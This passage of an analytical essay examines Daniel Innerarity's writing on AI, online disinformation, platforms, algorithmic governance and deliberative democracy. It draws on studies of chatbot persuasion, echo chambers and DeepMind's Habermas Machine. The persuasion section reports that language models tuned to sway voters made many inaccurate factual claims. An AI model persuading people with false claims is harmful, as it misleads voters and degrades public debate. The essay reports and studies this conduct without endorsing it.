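His claims about responsibility and belonging have lasted better. In the introduction to the 2025 book, he writes that AI will have too little intelligence, not too much, until people have integrated it fairly into the human world and the natural environment. "Intelligence" here no longer means solving problems, so a model that proves theorems could still fall short of it. He also told UOC that people could at least ask a bureaucrat for an explanation, even if they didn't always get one, whereas machines would struggle to explain their decisions. ChatGPT will produce explanations on request, but a fluent explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, and nobody can hold the model to account for what it says.

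He is less clear about why humans belong to a society and machines don't. In his May 2023 *Clarín* column, Innerarity (2023) questioned the division between human and non-human, but he did so because of the climate crisis and didn't mention AI. He wrote that modern people had treated everything non-human as available for use, and he wanted an idea of justice that excludes no living being from the shared space of the earth. He also complained that social contract theories start from the will of sovereign subjects and overlook the ties between bodies that already affect one another in the same living space.

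In a single month he weakened the distinction between people and other living things while defending the one between people and machines. The two positions are consistent if what matters is being alive and having a habitat to lose. That criterion would exclude ChatGPT however well it performed, and it is a stronger basis for the distinction than common sense or late Beethoven. He doesn't draw this conclusion himself, and he ends the essay on the creative machine with a different contrast, that people don't know what art is any more than machines do but keep asking.

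## Disinformation, platforms and democratic debate

Innerarity had worked out most of his view of online falsehood before ChatGPT existed. In *La verdad en las democracias algorítmicas* (2020), an article for a Barcelona journal of international affairs, he and the disinformation researcher Carme Colomina argued that lying is as old as politics, but that lies now reached further and people passed them on more willingly.

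Their main evidence was a study of Twitter by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), who found that users were 70% more likely to share false stories than true ones. Bots spread both at the same rate, so the difference came from people. (The study covered only stories that fact-checkers had examined, so it compares disputed stories with each other and says little about ordinary news.)

Innerarity and Colomina give at least as much weight to distrust and the loss of intermediaries. Newspapers, parties, unions and parliaments used to select facts and connect them into a common account that people could accept or attack. Online, people can bypass them all and get far more material, but they are no better able to make sense of it. Those who distrust institutions look for like-minded people and believe rumours that fit their views. On this view, false posts and Donald Trump's rise are both symptoms of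 these problems, and deleting the posts doesn't treat the cause. The article doesn't show how much distrust causes belief in falsehoods and how much it results from that belief.

Innerarity writes of the "uberisation of truth" because producers and consumers of information now deal with each other directly. The name fits better than he seems to have intended, since Uber itself became an intermediary between driver and passenger, and the article later describes platforms in much the same way, as gatekeepers of what most citizens read.

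### What a democracy can ask of truth

Innerarity and Colomina write in their 2020 article that democracy exists so that people can use their freedom to hold opinions and decide together, not primarily to reveal the truth. They cite Hannah Arendt's phrase "the tyranny of truth", since a truth beyond discussion leaves citizens nothing to decide. But they also write that debate needs reliable information and that people must still be able to call things "true" or "false".

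The two claims are compatible if they apply to different things. How long patients wait for surgery is a matter of fact, and a false figure ruins the debate about it, but whether shorter waits justify higher taxes is not a factual question. Some cases fall in between and are harder, as when a politician quotes a correct figure but leaves out the one that would change its meaning. Neither fact-checkers nor Innerarity has a good rule for those cases.

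Innerarity wrote about the theme in *El País*, in *La democracia y la verdad* (10 September 2020) and *La mentira en política* (1 September 2025). The later column, published nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, still opens with the many chances to lie that political confrontation offers, rather than with machines.

In 2020 Innerarity was more worried about measures against disinformation than many who wrote on the subject. Facebook, Google and Twitter had agreed a voluntary code with the EU in 2018, and he and Colomina thought this made them private censors. They also pointed to Hungary, where laws supposedly aimed at disinformation made it easier to pursue the opposition. They concluded that the digital revolution needs ethics, not censorship. This fits poorly with his later argument that codes of ethics miss the political question, and he has since called for a good deal of legislation.

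### Once text and images are cheap

*Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024), which UNESCO commissioned from Innerarity and published, lists faked videos, abuse of candidates and messages aimed at narrow groups of voters as threats to elections. Innerarity had already described deepfakes in 2020 as the death of "seeing is believing", so generative AI mainly made an expected problem easier to create. He says little about generative AI specifically, except that its full effects are yet to be seen.

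Innerarity's more original claim is that public debate would be poor even without liars. He blames features of the internet that people once praised. Anyone can publish, so ideas spread unchecked; the volume of news and opinion confuses people; anonymity encourages irresponsibility; and open systems are easy to hack. He doesn't spell out how generative AI affects each of these, but most obviously it adds to the volume. One person can now post two hundred differently worded versions of a claim, which makes the debate harder to follow even if the claim is true.

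The report is weaker on manipulation. Innerarity writes that campaigns can use AI to profile individual voters and that platforms create echo chambers, in which people meet only views like their own. For both claims he relies mainly on an article by Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official who wrote the foreword. Better evidence on echo chambers was already available in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023). In that experiment, researchers cut the amount of like-minded content that about 23,000 users saw by about a third for three months during the 2020 American election campaign, and polarisation didn't measurably change. Three months is a short time to undo years of habit, but the result is a reason to be cautious about blaming Facebook's feed for polarisation.

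Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested the persuasive power of chatbots directly, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Almost 77,000 people in Britain took part in three experiments with 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared people who had talked to a persuasive model with a control group. Some findings:

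- A conversation moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a written message of about 200 words from the same model.
- Between 36% and 42% of the effect was still there a month later.
- Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point.
- With the most persuasive combination of methods, opinions moved by about 16 points on average, but roughly 30% of the model's factual claims were inaccurate.

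These results support Innerarity's general worry about disinformation, since the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. They also support his focus on owners, because those who train a model influence its persuasiveness more than those who collect data on its users. But they count against his emphasis on individual profiles, since the models persuaded mostly by filling their answers with information. This is also in tension with his remark in the UNESCO report that public conversation depends less on objectivity than on subjective interpretation, because people were at least responding to what looked like facts.

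*Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) found smaller effects in a real presidential race. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about ten points. In all these experiments, people had agreed to talk politics with a chatbot. Campaigns still have to get voters to do that, so the experiments measure how far a conversation can move voters, not how many votes AI has changed.

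### Whom he asks to act

Innerarity asks the most of states, which he wants to regulate before harm occurs, because large companies can easily pay fines and a society often can't undo the damage. He also wants independent supervision, audits of algorithms, public treatment of data as a common good and compulsory identification of AI-generated content. He thinks platforms should disclose how they sort information and suggest posts, and that citizens need a civic education that prepares them for the digital world. He accepts that society may need to stop or reject some applications of technology, a stronger position than the tone of his essay on the moratorium suggests.

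Innerarity contradicts himself on fact-checking, calling its efficacy limited in one chapter and proven in another, though both can be true. *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan et al., 2020) found that corrections of Trump's claims made people's beliefs more accurate without changing what they thought of Trump. If that is typical, fact-checkers can improve the information in a debate but not decide its outcome.

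Labels have a similar limit. In the voter experiments, participants knew they were talking to an AI, and it still persuaded some of them. A label helps people who would otherwise mistake a fake video for a real one, but it does much less to counter arguments from a chatbot that people already know is an AI.

Later events have weakened the case for Innerarity's recommendation that states encourage companies to adopt codes of good practice. Twitter, under Elon Musk, left the EU's voluntary code in May 2023, and Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme in January 2025. Voluntary commitments do little to bind owners who can drop them when the political climate changes. Innerarity himself had said that self-regulation was insufficient, and the EU's Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, fits his argument better.

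Innerarity wants governments to ensure a "balanced and preventive narrative" about AI, so that citizens understand it and feel protected. This conflicts with his 2020 warning that a democracy must guard against its own powers more than against foreign ones, because a government in charge of that narrative is a good example of such a domestic power.

Innerarity says less about journalism than his diagnosis calls for. If the loss of intermediaries is half the problem, someone has to pay for new ones or rescue the old. The 2020 article did note that insecure jobs had damaged the press. In LLYC's *The coming disinformation* (2026), a conversation published by a communications consultancy, he talks with the journalist Pepa Bueno about a balance between "classical" media and social networks, which people had first welcomed as a gain for democracy. Bueno says that disinformation is hard to identify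 because everyone lives inside it. She also says that urgency affects how newsrooms work, a point more useful to an editor than most of the UNESCO recommendations.

### Against a democracy of recommendations

Amazon suggests a book by comparing a customer's clicks and purchases with those of other people. In a democracy of recommendations, a government would infer citizens' political wishes in the same way and act on them. Innerarity told UOC that this is still fairly utopian, though he wouldn't be surprised if people with technological power dreamed of it. The physicist César Hidalgo came close to an actual plan in 2018, when he suggested that citizens could train software agents to vote for them.

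In his 2024 article on algorithmic governance, Innerarity fairly describes why the idea is attractive. Algorithms are supposed to be neutral while also respecting each person's wishes. An election gives a citizen one choice among a few parties every few years, while data record what people do every day. He has four main objections.

Innerarity calls predictive algorithms "very conservative" because their data record what people did under the conditions they had. Suppose a city finds that most residents drive to work and concludes that they want wider roads. Many of them may drive only because there is no bus. A designer could reply that the system should also include a survey of what people would do if there were a bus. That would be an improvement, but the system would then rely on what people say they want instead of inferring it from their behavior.

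Innerarity also objects that people form and revise their preferences, often by arguing with others. He distinguishes what we want from what we want to want, a distinction best known from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A man may watch angry political videos every night and also wish his country had less of that kind of politics. His viewing history records the first preference but not the second, which only he can report. Innerarity worries that a consumer's minimal, implicit will would replace a citizen's explicit one.

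Even perfect knowledge of everybody's wishes would not resolve the conflicts between them. Innerarity (2023), in *Justicia algorítmica y autodeterminación deliberativa*, argues that societies contain several ideas of justice, and that reconciling them takes political compromise rather than a technique for adding them up. But elections also add up preferences. When Ana Sofía Cardenal, the political scientist who interviewed him for UOC, asked whether deliberative democracy was a necessary fiction, he agreed that it was a fiction, but said it helps set a limit to merely aggregating interests. He also said he didn't really know how to achieve it. His case against aggregation is therefore much stronger than his case for deliberative democracy.

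The last objection is about who may decide and who answers for the result. Innerarity holds that the ultimate argument for democracy is that citizens have the right to decide, even if they use it badly. He thinks democracy usually decides better than its rivals, but he doesn't rest the argument on that. This is his strongest argument because no improvement in AI can weaken it. Even if a system predicted perfectly which pension law would satisfy most people, they would not have governed themselves by receiving it.

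Innerarity says that algorithmic governance can be democratic when the people have expressly authorised its goals and procedures. A parliament could therefore hand some decisions to a recommendation system, as long as parliament could later change the system's goals or take the decisions back.

### Dividing up school places

Innerarity concedes that algorithmic governance can correct some human biases, identify preferences and measure whether a policy worked. He also accepts a list of six tasks for which AI is very useful to governments: allocating resources, analysing large amounts of data, making up for a lack of experts, predicting scenarios, handling repetitive procedures, and summarising varied information. But he says it can't choose the goals.

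Innerarity's example is the system that assigns pupils to schools in New York. It can give priority to families' wishes or to a social mix in each school, and there are good reasons for both. He gives no figures.

Two schools, North and South, have 50 places each. Of 100 pupils, 60 come from richer families and 40 from poorer ones. North is the first choice of 55 richer and 15 poorer pupils, and the other 5 richer and 25 poorer pupils prefer South.

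| Rule | Richer and poorer pupils at North | Richer and poorer pupils at South | Pupils who get their first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery for North | about 39 and 11 | about 21 and 29 | 80 |
| Poorer applicants to North go first | 35 and 15 | 25 and 25 | 80 |
| Same mix in both schools | 30 and 20 | 30 and 20 | 70 |

A computer can fill in this table, but it can't determine which row is best. Under the third rule, the schools are equally mixed, but ten more pupils lose their first choice, including five poorer pupils who must go to North against their wishes. Someone has to decide whether that is worth it, and those families are entitled to an argument about it. So far this is Innerarity's point.

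The second row complicates this because it improves the mix compared with the lottery without reducing the number of first choices. People arguing about "choice against cohesion" might never have noticed that this was possible. It does leave richer pupils worse off, since all 20 disappointed pupils now come from that group. Calculation can thus change which goals people think are in conflict. Innerarity allows for this when he writes that ends and means condition each other, but his sharp line between technical and political questions makes it easy to miss.

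### A machine that drafts common ground

*AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* is a more direct test of his account of deliberation. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published it in 2024 and named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. Members of a small group in Britain each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted many possible group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. The members then criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

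The project had 5,734 participants in total. They preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population. The human mediators were other participants, not professionals, so the machine had only a modest advantage over amateurs.

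The shift in opinions supports Innerarity's claim that people revise their preferences when they meet other views. But the system doesn't fit neatly into his contrast between inferring preferences and deliberating, because its middle step is a recommendation engine that predicts what each person would like and selects accordingly. The process still counts as deliberation in his sense because people wrote the opinions, criticised the draft and could reject the result.

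He could still object that the participants exchanged messages with a machine, not with each other, so nobody had to justify a view to the person it would affect. The groups also had nothing to decide, and agreeing on a paragraph about the voting age is easier than agreeing on who gets the places at North. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later essay by members of the team, argues that such tools could let many more people deliberate without making the discussion shallower. If they do, they would supply part of the method that Innerarity told Cardenal he didn't have.

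### Objections, and Cortina's darker view

Cardenal also raised what may be the best objection to Innerarity's worries about autonomy: radio and television influenced people's opinions too, so perhaps the independent, reflective citizen never existed. He responded with his remarks on digital hysteria and the need for calm, which don't answer the objection. A better reply, found in his own texts, is that citizens don't have to be free of influence to govern themselves, as long as they can find out what is influencing them and change their minds. When she suggested that he might be warning of things that hadn't happened yet, he replied more directly that algorithmic governance was coming, had already caused serious cases, and called for arguments prepared in advance.

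Adela Cortina, an emeritus professor of ethics in Valencia who also works in the tradition of Habermas, is more alarmed. In *¿Ética o ideología de la inteligencia artificial?* (2026), she says that the first duty of an ethics of science is not to deceive, and that the structure of platforms, networks and algorithms is an almost insurmountable obstacle to fulfilling it. In *¿Inteligencia artificial comunicativa?* (2026), she accuses the big technology companies of announcing astonishing innovations to keep the "sacred fire" of public interest burning. Innerarity also blames the structure of the digital environment, but he thinks that politics can change it and that much of the fear is excessive. Cortina's suspicion fits the persuasion experiments better, since a company that trains a chatbot to persuade has a reason to tolerate some falsehood.

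In 2020 Innerarity used "algorithmic democracy" for two opposite pictures: a neutral AI that would rise above human passions, and a network poisoned by private interests. The second picture now takes up much more of the discussion. In September 2026 he co-wrote the introduction to RECERCA's issue on algorithmic democracy, whose contributors write about transparency, resistance to algorithms, small-scale influencers on TikTok and the "digital domestication" of democracy in the manner of Huxley's *Brave New World*.
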